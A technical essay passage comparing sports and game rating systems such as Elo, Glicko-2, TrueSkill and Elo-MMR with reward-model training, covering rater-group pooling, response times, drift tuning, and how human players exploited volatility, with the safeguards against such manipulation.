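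*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* tested how well a model can predict a person's preferences from a few choices, using data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, on most of the participants, then showed it a few choices from people it had not seen and had it predict another. It was right 58% of the time after 4 choices and 63% after 16. For people like those in its training data, the figures were 61% and 68%. A learned prior helps less when the new person is unlike the people it was learned from.

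### Shrink groups towards a shared reward

Tennis players compete on hard, clay and grass courts, and many are much better on one than on another. A single rating hides this, while three separate ratings leave the grass rating dependent on a few weeks of matches a year. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Match Results*, use a compromise:

θ(player, surface, season) = μ(player, season) + δ(player, surface)

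Overall strength μ follows a random walk from season to season, and the surface effect δ stays fixed. The model assumes the surface effects come from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its spread from the data. A player with few matches on grass therefore gets a grass effect close to zero, and one with a long record of winning there gets a large one. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Hu and Wang fitted the model to 28,658 men's matches among 485 players.

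*Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) describes another method, which keeps three ratings for each player but links them with covariances. If a player's clay and grass strengths have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, a win that adds 20 points to the clay rating also adds 16 to the grass rating.

Rater groups can take the place of surfaces:

η(group, period) = η(shared, period) + δ(group)

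Suppose the shared weight on caution is 1.0, so that 73% of raters choose the more cautious of two answers that differ by one unit. A new vendor's raters choose it only 45% of the time, which on its own implies a weight of −0.20. If groups typically differ from the shared weight by a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate depends on how many comparisons the new group has made:

| Comparisons from the new group | Estimated weight | Predicted rate of choosing the cautious answer |
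|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 65% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 2,000 | −0.17 | 46% |

With 20 comparisons, the observed 45% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to treat as the true rate but is still useful evidence.

The analogy is weakest for the spread of 0.3. Hu and Wang can estimate the spread of surface effects from hundreds of players, but a team with five vendors would have only five groups, so its estimate would be very uncertain. A safer approach is to try a few values and see which one best predicts later choices.

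Letting only the shared part drift also leaves far fewer weights to estimate. Five groups over 24 months need 29 sets of weights, compared with 120 if every group has its own set each month. But the model can't follow a group whose tastes change while the others' stay the same.

*PandaSkill* (De Bois, Parmentier and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea in professional *League of Legends*, where teams play nearly all their games within their own region. It gives each player an individual rating plus a rating shared by everyone in the region. Domestic games update only the individual ratings and international games only the regional ones, so a Korean team's win abroad raises every Korean player's rating. When the individual ratings came from match results, adding the regional rating raised accuracy on games between regions from 67.4% to 69.2%. When they came from scores for individual performance,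 accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.1%. Accuracy within regions fell by half a percentage point in the first case and didn't change in the second. The two main international tournaments supplied only about 900 of the 37,388 games, so the smaller gain could be luck, but the larger one is unlikely to be.

### Get more out of each comparison

A 6–0, 6–0 win in tennis is stronger evidence of skill than a win in two tie-breaks, but standard Elo treats them the same. *A Unified Server Quality Metric for Tennis* (2026) cites work in which weighted Elo, which counts the margin of victory, predicted better than standard Elo. After trying several methods, Kovalchik also chose to use margins of victory for the weekly ratings introduced in *Player Ratings Tables Go Live!* (2019).

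In English football, Duffield and colleagues replaced win, draw or loss with the number of goals each side scored, and gave each team separate strengths in attack and defence. In the test season, log loss for match results fell from 0.961–0.965 to 0.950–0.954. Giving each of the three outcomes a one-third chance would score 1.099. The gain is small, but the model was predicting goals and had not been tuned for results.

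More detailed statistics don't always improve ratings. *PandaSkill*'s performance scores combine kills, gold and a dozen other statistics, yet ratings based on them correctly predicted 64.8% of all games, while ratings based on results alone predicted 65.6%. Some statistics also look more informative than they are. Hu and Wang estimated how much of a stronger player's advantage on hard courts comes through better serving. The share was 0.52 when they measured serving in the first set and 0.95 when they measured it over the whole match. It rose partly because the whole-match figure includes the points that decided the match.

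In reward modelling, the nearest thing to a margin of victory is a rater's statement that one answer is "much better" or "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model puts a ceiling on what this can add. Suppose a team could observe the difference that the rater perceived, meaning the reward gap plus the random disturbance, instead of only which answer came out ahead. Each comparison would then supply 1/3 of a unit of information however large the gap. A choice alone supplies p(1 − p), which is almost as much for an even pair but very little for a lopsided one:

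| Chance of choosing the better answer | Choice only | Choice and response time | Perceived difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 76% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Strength ratings are therefore most useful for pairs with a clear winner. For close pairs, they can add at most a third more information, and they add less in practice because rating scales have only a few steps and people use them differently.

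The response-time column uses the model of choice in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. A person's leaning drifts towards the better answer at a speed set by the reward gap, with random jitter, until it reaches one of two thresholds. Larger gaps produce faster decisions. If we score a choice of one answer as +1 and of the other as −1, then

average choice / average response time = 2 × reward gap

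For a gap of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23 in the model's units, so the ratio is 2. The information per comparison from choice and time together equals the average decision time. For an even pair that is 0.25, the same as from the choice alone, so timing adds nothing when someone has no preference. For a pair with a 90% favourite, timing doubles the information.

In simulations with a simple transformer, adding response times raised accuracy from 78% to 89% on unfamiliar kinds of rater, but lowered it from 94% to 88% on familiar ones. Response times also helped GPT-2 predict the food choices of new participants, raising its accuracy from 58% to 61% with 4 examples and from 63% to 71% with 16.

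The paper's proof that choices alone aren't enough applies to a transformer that converts a summary of the choices into a reward with one fixed linear step. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't have that limitation, because with enough varied comparisons it recovers the size of the gaps from how often people choose each answer. The argument for response times is that they reduce the number of comparisons needed, but how much they reduce it depends on the diffusion model being right.

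That is doubtful for AI responses. People need longer to read longer answers, and they speed up as a session goes on. Difficult choices don't reliably take longer either, as the tweet-labelling study showed. The formula also uses averages, so it needs several like-minded raters to judge the same pair, and most preference datasets have one judgment per pair. Asking raters how strong their preference is would be cheaper, and their answers would be easier to interpret. Still, recording response times adds almost nothing to the cost of collecting data, and a team can't collect them later.

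### Revise old estimates with new labels

Suppose two newcomers, A and B, play only each other until their relative strength is clear. A then enters a tournament and beats established players. B must also be stronger than anyone thought, but Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill don't change B's rating because B hasn't played. Coulom uses this case to argue for fitting every player's whole history at once. Dangauthier and colleagues give a similar example in which A beats B and B later turns out to be very strong, which means A's old rating was too low.

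Both systems use the same random walk as the filters in the previous section, but they estimate a player's strength at each point from later games as well as earlier ones. TrueSkill Through Time passes through the years repeatedly in both directions until the estimates stop changing. This took less than ten minutes on 3.5 million chess games from 1850 to 2006. Bobby Fischer played no competitive games between 1972 and 1992, and the uncertainty about his strength grows very large in those years, then shrinks as his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky approaches. A filter's uncertainty would have kept growing until the rematch.

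Whole-History Rating instead finds the most likely rating for every player on every day they played. Within a player's history, each rating is linked directly only to the ones just before and after it, so updating a history takes time proportional to its length. The method now produces unofficial world ratings for Go and ratings for the board game renju, as Renju News' *Whole-History Rating (WHR) and Renju Rating* explains for renju.

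Coulom tested Whole-History Rating on 2.3 million games from an online Go server. It predicted the winner in 55.8% of games, compared with 55.1% for Elo and 55.5% for both Glicko and TrueSkill. All the figures are low because the server tries to match equal players. A Bradley-Terry fit that assumed constant player strengths reached 55.7%. Most of the improvement over Elo therefore came from keeping every game and fitting all the players together, and only a little from modelling changes in strength.

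Smoothing improves a reward model's estimate of what raters wanted in the past, but it shouldn't improve today's scores if a filtered reward head keeps a full covariance matrix. Filtering and smoothing give the same answer at the latest date by definition, as Duffield and colleagues point out, because there are no later data to use. Whole-History Rating gives better current ratings than Glicko and TrueSkill because those two systems discard the correlations between players. The full covariance matrix already keeps the corresponding correlations between the reward head's weights.

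Take the earlier weight with a mean of 1.0, a variance of 0.04 and a drift variance of 0.01 per week. Suppose those figures describe the end of spring, and nine weeks pass without labels. Summer's comparisons then bring the weight to 0.6, again with a variance of 0.04. Smoothing moves the spring estimate by a fraction

G = 0.04 / (0.04 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.31

of the difference between summer's estimate and what spring's estimate had predicted. That gives 1.0 − 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Some of the apparent change since spring was probably an error in the spring estimate. If only one week had passed, G would be 0.8 and the revised estimate 0.68.

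A team can use the revised figure to judge whether it trained a policy on a mistaken target or tastes changed afterwards. Smoothing also keeps one odd batch of labels from looking like a change of taste. In Duffield and colleagues' football ratings, Argentina's filtered rating dropped sharply after its World Cup defeat by Saudi Arabia, while its smoothed rating changed much less.

Smoothing assumes gradual change, so it will spread the effect of new instructions into the weeks before anyone had read them. If the team adds a variance of 1 on the day the instructions change, G in the example falls to 0.04, and the spring estimate barely moves. Smoothed estimates also use later data, so they are unsuitable for testing forecasts. For this reason, Hu and Wang refit their model for every season using only earlier matches.

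### When a simpler rating predicts better

All these remedies add structure to a model, and structure can cost more than it gains. Tang and colleagues measured this on the eight datasets mentioned earlier. They compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill with two more flexible systems. One of these, called pairwise, ignores ratings and predicts from the past results between the same two players. The other, Elo2k, is a multidimensional version of Elo that gives each player two lists of numbers, u and v, and predicts

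P(i beats j) = σ(u_i · v_j − u_j · v_i)

Unlike Elo, it can represent cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. With one number in each list, a player's (u, v) is a point on a plane. Three players spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1.5 would each beat the next 88% of the time. Elo would give all three the same rating and predict 50% for every game.

To test the Bradley-Terry model, Tang and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, fitted ratings to one half, and checked whether adding those ratings as extra predictors improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. If the model were exactly true, the added ratings wouldn't improve the fit. The test rejected a fixed Bradley-Terry model in six datasets. It didn't reject the model for Chatbot Arena or the card game Hearthstone, but a second version, designed to detect cycles, did. A rejected model may still predict well, because a test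 with 1.5 million votes can detect departures too small to matter.

The log losses show what the extra flexibility was worth, with four numbers in each of Elo2k's lists:

| Dataset | Results per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
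| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

In the six datasets with at most about 200 results per player, a system with a single strength score always did best, though plain Elo did worse than Elo2k in Go and very slightly worse in chess. In Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck, the flexible systems did best. Chatbot Arena had the most data per item, but Elo2k brought no improvement there, so any cycles among whole AI models must be weak.

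Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing a system's total loss into two parts:

total loss = loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight + regret

The first part is smaller for a flexible model. The second part, regret, is the extra loss from learning the parameters along the way, and it tends to be larger when there are more parameters. For Elo, with N players and T games, the theorem mentioned earlier limits the average regret per game to a constant times √(N/T). Elo2k has no such guarantee because its loss is not convex, so gradient descent can settle on a poor solution.

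The bound gives the right intuition but is too loose to give useful numbers. The values in the proof make the constant about 21. Tennis has 26 games per player, so the bound allows average regret as high as 4.1, while predicting 50% for every game gives a loss of only 0.693. Even with Chatbot Arena's data, the limit is 0.2, far larger than any difference in the table.

The simulations are better evidence. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games among either 1,000 or 100 players, whose strengths had a clear order but didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Elo had the lower loss with 1,000 players. With 100 players, and so ten times as much data on each, Elo2k or pairwise could do better. When strengths also changed during the simulation and players met opponents of similar rank, Elo still did reasonably well, but Elo2k got much worse. A further test that changed only the number of games,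 not the matchups, showed the same reversal. Elo2k and pairwise generally needed more than about 1,000 games for every player to beat Elo.

### Uneven pairings can reverse the order

A simple rating can also put players in the wrong order, and more data won't correct it. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players in which Player 2 is better than Player 3. Player 2 would win 60% of games between them, and would do at least as well as Player 3 against everyone else. But the two never meet. Player 3 plays only Player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 plays Player 1, who almost always wins, and Player 4, whom Player 2 beats 70% of the time. Player 4 is about as strong as Player 5.

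The fitted scores, 0.89 for Player 2 and 4.60 for Player 3, imply that Player 3 would win 98% of games between the two, but the true figure is 40%. Elo rates Player 3 much higher because Player 3 wins 99% of games against Player 5. Player 2 would also win 99% of those games, but this can't be inferred from the data. After 10,000 simulated games, the 90% intervals for the two scores were far apart, so the uncertainty estimates didn't reveal the error. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the ratings follow the order of average win rates, and this error can't occur in this example.

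Preference data also come from uneven pairings. If raters have compared a new style of answer only with poor answers, the reward model may score that style far too high, and training will teach the policy to use it often. A few hundred direct comparisons between the new style and the best existing answers would reveal the problem.

### What to count instead of comparisons per response

A reward model applies the same weights to every response, so a preference dataset with about one comparison per response can still have 100,000 comparisons that help estimate the weight for length. Such data look very sparse by Tang and colleagues' measure, but because the weights are shared, the threshold of 1,000 games per player doesn't convert into a number of comparisons for a reward model.

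Comparisons run short when a team wants the weights to differ by rater group, topic and period. Splitting 40,000 comparisons across five groups, ten topics and eight quarters gives 400 cells with an average of 100 comparisons each. A choice rate based on 100 comparisons has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two quarters has a standard error of 7 points, so a real change of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Detecting it fairly reliably takes about 400 comparisons per cell.

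Even that count can overstate the evidence. If the two answers differ in caution in only 5 of a cell's 100 comparisons, the cell provides almost no information about the weight on caution. A better measure for a single weight is its information, the sum of p(1 − p)u² over the comparisons, where u is the difference between the two responses on that feature. Five evenly matched pairs (p = 0.5) that differ by one unit supply 1.25 units of information, which leaves a standard error of 0.9 on the weight. Raters need to be counted separately, because 100 choices by two people mostly reflect those two people's preferences.

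Apparent cycles are another reason to look at groups before adding dimensions. Suppose one third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A single reward has to score the three answers equally and predict 50% for every pair. Giving each group its own offset solves this with ordinary scores, provided the team knows which group each rater belongs to.

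A team with 400 comparisons in its largest cells and 20 in most of the others should start with one shared reward that drifts slowly. It can then add a small, fixed offset for each group, shrunk towards zero, and keep these offsets if they improve predictions of later choices. Modelling separate drift for each group and topic can wait until the next rounds of labelling have added enough comparisons to the cells that now hold 20.

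## Tune the volatility and limit its abuse

The earlier examples gave the filtered reward head a drift variance of 0.01 per week, chosen only for illustration. A team has to estimate its own value from data and decide whether to keep it fixed or let it respond to events. In Glicko-2 it responds, because surprising results raise a player's volatility, and higher volatility makes later results move the rating further. Players found ways to exploit this, and a reward model built the same way would have the same weakness.

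### A surprise has two explanations

Suppose raters choose the shorter of two answers half the time, and one rater chooses it in 16 of 20 comparisons. That rater may have come to prefer short answers, or the result may be chance. A rater whose rate is still 50% would choose the shorter answer 16 or more times in about 0.6% of such sets, so a team of 200 raters should expect about one such result by chance each time every rater completes 20 comparisons. The rater's next 20 comparisons are more informative, because they should include about 10 short choices if the first result was luck and about 16 if the rater's taste has changed.

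The model should learn faster from recent comparisons if tastes have moved, but learn less from each of a rater's choices if that rater is inconsistent. One way to model inconsistency is to divide the reward gap by a noise scale for each rater before applying the logistic curve. A rater with a scale of 2 picks the better answer 67% of the time when a typical rater, with a scale of 1, picks it 80% of the time. When the two answers are equally good, the noisier rater's choice carries a quarter of the usual information about the reward gap.

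Duffield and colleagues point out that match results can't determine the overall scale of strength, drift and noise, because multiplying all three by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model sets the noise scale to 1 and measures drift relative to it. A team can still estimate how noise differs between groups it can identify in advance, as in tennis, where three-set matches are more random than five-set ones. US Chess (2024) proposes measuring the variability of a player's tournament performances separately from the rating. This estimate would affect which section the player competes in, but not how fast their rating moves. In its example, a player rated 1750 has a 90% range of 1736 to 1942, so a tournament director might move them from the under-1800 section to the under-2000 section.

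The order of the surprises also helps set the drift variance, because drift tends to produce several surprises in a row in the same direction. A team can multiply each week's surprise (the actual rate minus the predicted rate) by the next week's and average the products. The average should be close to zero if the drift variance is right. If it is positive, the scores lag behind and the drift variance is too small. If it is negative, the drift variance is too large, so the scores move too far one week and back the next.

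### Fit one drift variance to past forecasts

The simplest way to choose a drift variance is a grid search. For each of several candidate values, the team replays its stored comparisons through the filter in date order, recording the predicted probability of each result before the filter is updated with that result. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest average log loss. Since every forecast uses only earlier results, the log losses add up to the negative log-probability that the model gives to the whole history. The winning candidate is therefore also the maximum-likelihood estimate, apart from errors from the filter's approximations.

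The candidate values for the drift variance can be far apart. In the earlier Elo calculation, K = 32 was best for a player whose strength typically shifts by 16 points between games. Using K = 16 or K = 64 instead is equivalent to misjudging the drift variance by a factor of four. This raises the variance of the rating error by about a quarter, but adds only about 0.006 to the log loss in even games. Steps of a factor of four are therefore small enough to start with. The grid should also include zero, so the team can see whether allowing for drift improves the forecasts at all.

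Grid search becomes slow when there are many settings to tune, such as a separate drift variance for each type of weight. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the usual alternative. It starts with a guess, smooths the whole history using that guess, and then re-estimates the drift variance from the smoothed path:

new drift variance = average of [(change)² + variance of the change] / weeks elapsed

It repeats the two steps until the value settles. For example, smoothing put one weight at 0.88 in spring and 0.60 nine weeks later. The squared change is 0.077, and the remaining uncertainty about the change adds 0.047. Dividing the total by nine gives 0.014 per week, which would replace 0.010 in the next round. A real estimate would average over many intervals and many weights.

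Both methods can fit a single jump as steady drift. If new instructions move a weight by 1.0 once in a year of otherwise stable tastes, the squared change averages 1/52, or 0.019, per week. That is nearly twice the drift in the example, and the filter would apply it in all 52 weeks. Adding extra variance only on the known dates of such changes, as suggested earlier for the filtered reward head, avoids this. Duffield and colleagues suggest a similar split for sport, with one drift rate during the season and another between seasons.

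Their tennis experiment shows how EM can go wrong. They tuned several systems on women's matches from 2019 to 2021 and tested them on 2022. Each system had two settings, the drift variance and a newcomer's initial variance. For three of the systems, they traced 1,000 rounds of EM from each of three starting points. The first was a version of TrueSkill, which represents each player's strength with a normal curve. The second used the same model but represented strength with a set of random samples, and the third allowed only a fixed set of strength levels. EM found the best settings for the sampling and fixed-level versions. In the TrueSkill version, the normal curve distorted the likelihood, and EM missed the best settings.

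On the 2022 matches, the TrueSkill version had a log loss of 0.668, while Elo, Glicko and the fixed-level model all scored 0.636. A coin flip would score 0.693, so the TrueSkill version made less than half of the others' improvement over chance. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the failed search was the cause. An extended Kalman filter, which also uses normal curves and which they also tuned with EM, scored 0.635, so normal curves don't always lead to this problem. The gap was already visible in the training data, where the TrueSkill version's loss was 0.650 against 0.640 for Elo. A team that uses EM should therefore also run the filter at a few other values and compare the result with plain Elo or its reward-model equivalent.

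### How Glicko-2 changes a player's volatility

A model with a single drift variance assumes that every player's skill is equally changeable. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, objected that a fixed variance doesn't allow for sudden changes. He let the variance itself change over time, as some models of financial markets do, and applied this approach to American football and chess. Glicko-2 is a practical system built on this idea. Glickman explains that when results don't fit a player's rating, the rating should move further than usual because the player's skill may really have changed.

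gno.land's *glicko2.gno* sets out the calculation as computer code. For each player and rating period, it goes as follows:

1. Put the rating and RD on the natural scale by subtracting 1500 from the rating and dividing both by 173.7. Call the results m and d. The volatility, w, is already on this scale, and its usual starting value of 0.06 is about 10 rating points per period.
2. Estimate the player's strength from this period's games alone. Its variance is v = 1/Σ g²E(1 − E), and it lies above the old rating by D = v × Σ g(S − E), with g and E as in Glicko.
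3. Use D to find the new volatility.
4. Add the new volatility's square to d², to allow for drift.
5. Update the rating and RD as in Glicko, and convert them back to points.

The third step is the new one. Before the games, the model expects D to have a mean of zero and a variance of

W = d² + v + w²

The three terms are the uncertainty about the old rating, the luck in the games, and drift. The new volatility then satisfies

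ln(w_new²/w²) = tau² × w_new²/(2W) × (D²/W − 1)

where W uses w_new. Glickman writes the constant tau with the Greek letter, but the word keeps it distinct from the drift variance τ².

The last factor on the right compares the surprise with its expected size. The volatility rises if D² is larger than W and falls if it is smaller. The middle factor depends on the share of W that comes from drift. That share is usually tiny, so the volatility tends to change slowly. Tau, which sets how readily the volatility changes, is the model's standard deviation for the change in log w² from one period to the next. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the volatility by 1.11 when tau is 0.2, by 1.28 when it is 0.5, and by 1.82 when it is 1.2.

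The results of one rating period usually change the volatility far less than that. Suppose a player with an RD of 50 and a volatility of 0.06 wins all ten games against opponents with the same rating and RD. D² is more than eight times W, but the volatility rises only to 0.0602 when tau is 0.5, and to 0.0612 when tau is 1.2.

Glickman advises choosing the tau between 0.3 and 1.2 that predicts results most accurately, or going as low as 0.2 if very improbable sets of results are expected. gno.land copies this advice into its code. *The Glicko-2 Rating System*, the manual for the PlayerRatings statistics package, gives a default of 1.2, roughly tuned on chess data. Setting tau to zero or below in that package freezes every volatility, so it is easy to test whether letting volatility change helps.

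Since w_new appears on both sides, software has to solve for it by repeated approximation. According to his website, Glicko Ratings, Glickman corrected an unstable version of this procedure in February 2012 and made a smaller correction in March 2022, so older software may still contain the errors. In step 4, gno.land's newer code mistakenly adds the square of the old volatility instead of the square of the new one, which delays the effect of a surprising result by one period.

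### Glickman's worked example

In Glickman's example, a player rated 1500, with an RD of 200 and a volatility of 0.06, beats one opponent and loses to two. Tau is 0.5.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | g | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | 0.995 | 0.639 | Win |
| 1550 | 100 | 0.953 | 0.432 | Loss |
| 1700 | 300 | 0.724 | 0.303 | Loss |

The player scores 1 point where the ratings predicted 1.37. On the natural scale, v is 1.779 and D is −0.484. The expected variance is

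W = 1.325 + 1.779 + 0.004 = 3.108

while D² is only 0.234. The results were therefore much less surprising than the model allowed for, and the volatility falls slightly, from 0.06 to 0.059996. The new RD is 151.52 and the new rating is 1464.05. Glickman's document gives 151.52 and 1464.06, and the difference of 0.01 comes from rounding in his intermediate steps.

Developers often test new software with the example, as in gno.land's code, but it barely checks the volatility step. Exglicko2, another library, runs it with inputs rounded to one decimal place. This changes the rating to about 1463 and the RD to about 155, yet the volatility still matches the example's to six decimal places. A program with a serious error in the volatility step could pass this test, so developers should also try a case with extreme results.

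### A temporary boost instead

Glicko-boost, which Glickman entered in a chess forecasting contest, handles sudden improvement without storing a volatility. After rating a month's games, it measures how far each player exceeded expectations:

Z = Σ g(S − E) / √(Σ g²E(1 − E))

By chance alone, Z would exceed 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. For players above that threshold, the system enlarges the RD they had at the start of the month,

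boosted RD = (1 + 0.201 × (Z − 1.96)) × RD + 17.5

and rates the month again. A player with an RD of 100 and a Z of 3 gets a boosted RD of 138, which nearly doubles the variance and so gives the month's results much more weight.

In Glickman's fictitious tournament, a player rated 2075 with an RD of 120 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated around 2270. Without the boost their rating would rise to 2265. The boost raises their starting RD to 153 and their final rating to 2330. Their RD after the tournament is 112 instead of 97, so a little of the effect carries over into the next month.

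Glickman chose the two constants, along with the system's other settings, by forecasting three later months of games, so they are tuned to predict chess results and another field would need different values. At the 2.5% false-alarm rate, about 25 of every 1,000 players who perform exactly as expected would get a boost each month.

The boost applies only after good months, so losing on purpose does not directly increase a player's RD. It might still do so indirectly, because a player who has deliberately lowered their rating can make an ordinary month look exceptional. Glickman does not prove that this can't benefit the player.

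### The Pokémon GO exploit

In 2020, Pokémon GO players found that losing on purpose could raise their eventual rating in the game's ranked mode, GO Battle League. A Reddit post from July of that year, which Norbe.7630 (2021) copied to a Guild Wars 2 forum, describes the method. Players first lose until their rating is far below their real skill. They can then win or lose at will against weak opponents, so they alternate between sets of all wins and sets of all losses. Their rating stays about level, but each extreme score raises their volatility, which in turn raises their RD. When they start playing normally, their rating recovers faster than their volatility declines. Their gains and losses are therefore still unusually large when they return to their true level, and a lucky streak takes them to a very high peak.

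The method works because Glicko-2 squares the surprise, D, which discards its direction. In the alternating sets, every surprise is the opposite of the one before, so the check that multiplies successive surprises would give a strongly negative average. That is a sign that the rating should move less, but Glicko-2 treats the alternation as evidence of rapid change.

The formulas also imply that the method takes a long time. Suppose a player starts with a volatility of 0.06 and alternates 5–0 and 0–5 sets against accurately rated opponents near their own rating. Doubling the volatility takes roughly 370 sets if tau is 0.5, and about 65 if tau is 1.2. After that, winning a set 5–0 raises the rating by about 44 points instead of 23, and the rating normally fluctuates about 40% more. IPS News' *Pokemon GO Battle League cheaters* likewise reported that deliberate losing could take someone into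 the top ten if they had a great deal of time.

The game's developer, Niantic, had not published its rating formula, so players inferred from how ratings behaved that the league used Glicko-2. The Reddit post describes how the exploit worked, but it is not a controlled test. Its explanation does fit Glicko-2's equations, and the same flaw appears in a simulation of a related system.

### A 523-point reward for losing

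TopCoder, a site for programming contests, also gives each competitor a volatility that multiplies changes in their rating. Its system resembles Glicko-2, but it ranks hundreds of contestants at once, while Glicko-2 works from games between two players. Ebtekar and Liu (2021) also note in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* that TopCoder caps the rating change from any one contest, and that the cap starts high for newcomers and falls with experience.

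The simulation appears in a blog post by EbTech, Ebtekar's username on the rival site Codeforces. It applied TopCoder's formulas to the Codeforces record of a leading competitor known as tourist. The simulated tourist got his real results for the first 45 rounds. For the next 45, he did the same except when his rating was above 2975, when he came last on purpose. He then competed honestly for 15 more rounds. His final rating was 3807, compared with the 3284 he would have had with his real results throughout.

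The strategy was only simulated, and a real competitor would have spent 45 rounds damaging their own record. But the simulation shows that a cap on single rating changes isn't enough protection. TopCoder had one, and the strategy still gained 523 points over many rounds. The gain was probably so large because tourist usually finished near the top. His rating was still climbing towards the level of his results, and the high volatility made every step bigger.

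### Ratings that never reward a worse result

Ebtekar and Liu designed a system, Elo-MMR, in which this can't happen. After each contest, it first converts a player's rank into a performance score, p, on the rating scale. In the simplest version, the new rating is the value of s that solves

(s − m)/V + π/(β√3) × tanh(π(s − p)/(β√12)) = 0

where m and V are the mean and variance of the player's strength before the contest, and β is the standard deviation of a performance. The first term pulls the rating towards its old value, and the second pulls it towards the new performance. Since tanh, an S-shaped function, always lies between −1 and 1, the second pull has a maximum, and the rating can never move by more than 1.81 × V/β.

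If a player's strength has a standard deviation of 100 points and β = 200, a performance 1,000 points below their rating lowers it by 91 points, the maximum. If performances followed a normal curve, the rating would fall by 200. A performance only 100 points below would lower it by 28 points, compared with 20 under a normal curve, so the limit mainly affects extreme results.

The full version also keeps a record of past performances and lets an erratic player's rating change more than a consistent player's, so it keeps some of the benefit of volatility. It is safe because old performances fade at a rate that doesn't depend on how good they were. Ebtekar and Liu use this to prove that a better result never lowers a rating. A higher rank gives a higher performance score, which gives a higher rating after the contest. That higher rating raises the performance score in the next contest, and so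 on up to the present.

The proof assumes that the player's set of contests and everyone else's ratings and relative order stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a player who skips unfavourable contests or arranges results with friends. Elo-MMR provides this guarantee without losing accuracy. On TopCoder contests, it correctly predicted the order of 73.1% of pairs, while TopCoder's system predicted 72.3%. On Codeforces contests, the figures were 78.6% and 78.5%.

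Other sites use simpler defences. According to a reply in the forum thread, Guild Wars 2 sets upper and lower limits on both volatility and RD. Lichess, which doesn't calculate volatility as Glicko-2 does, lowered the maximum RD allowed on its leaderboards. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a contributor's personal account, says this made cheaters easier to detect and stopped players from keeping a peak leaderboard position by not playing, because an inactive player's RD soon grows past the limit. Lichess also lowered its minimum RD so that active players' ratings fluctuate less. The contributor argues that full Glicko-2 would reduce abuse further because a manipulated rating would quickly return to normal. That is true once a player stops manipulating, but the Pokémon GO players exploited the same fast return.

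### Raters who gain influence by being surprising

No experiment appears to have tested volatility exploits on a reward model, so the risk described here is an inference from the mathematics. If a team gives more weight to raters whose recent choices were surprising, on the theory that those choices reveal a change in taste, it will also give more weight to erratic raters and to strategic raters who make surprising choices on purpose.

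Suppose ten raters each make the same number of comparisons. Nine choose the more cautious answer 73% of the time, and the tenth always chooses the less cautious one.

| Weight on the tenth rater | Pooled rate of choosing the cautious answer |
|---|---|
| Same as the others | 65.7% |
| Double | 59.7% |
| Four times | 50.5% |

At four times the normal weight, one person almost cancels out a clear preference shared by the other nine.

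A standard reward model doesn't have this weakness. Changing one vote from B to A reduces the total log loss by A's reward minus B's, so the fit that minimises the new total can't have a smaller gap between them than the old fit. If training finds that minimum, a vote for A therefore never lowers A's score relative to B's. The same is true if each comparison's weight depends only on its date. But if the weight depends on the rater's earlier choices, a rater could cast some votes against their own preference to give their later votes more weight.

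Players want high ratings, but paid raters have no rating to raise and usually little interest in steering the model. Careless raters are therefore probably a more common problem than strategic ones, except where anyone can vote. Volatility is also riskier in the shared weights than in a rater's personal offset, where a mistake affects only that rater.

### What each safeguard costs

Every defence against false alarms also slows the response to a real change.

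| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost when the change is real |
|---|---|---|
| One drift variance shared by all raters | Raters increasing their own influence by being erratic | The model follows fast-changing groups too slowly |
| A cap on each rater's share of the weight | One person moving the shared scores far | The team loses evidence, especially on topics few raters know |
| A limit on how far a batch can move a weight | Damage from one bad batch | A large change takes several batches to learn |
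| Confirmation on repeated comparisons | Mistaking noise for drift | Extra labels and a delay |

Sharing the drift variance loses the least accuracy of these. Suppose one group out of ten has a drift variance of 0.1 a week and the others have 0.01, so the average is 0.019. By the same reasoning as in the Elo calculation, using the average for everyone makes the error variance about 36% higher for the fast group, and 5% higher for the rest, than using each group's own value. This loss matters little unless the policy is meant to serve the fast group.

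Capping each rater at 5% of the total weight ensures that no rater can move a pooled choice rate by more than 5 percentage points. But a 5% cap requires at least 20 raters, so a team with four doctors labelling its medical comparisons would have to accept a looser cap on that topic or find more doctors. People with several accounts can also get around the cap.

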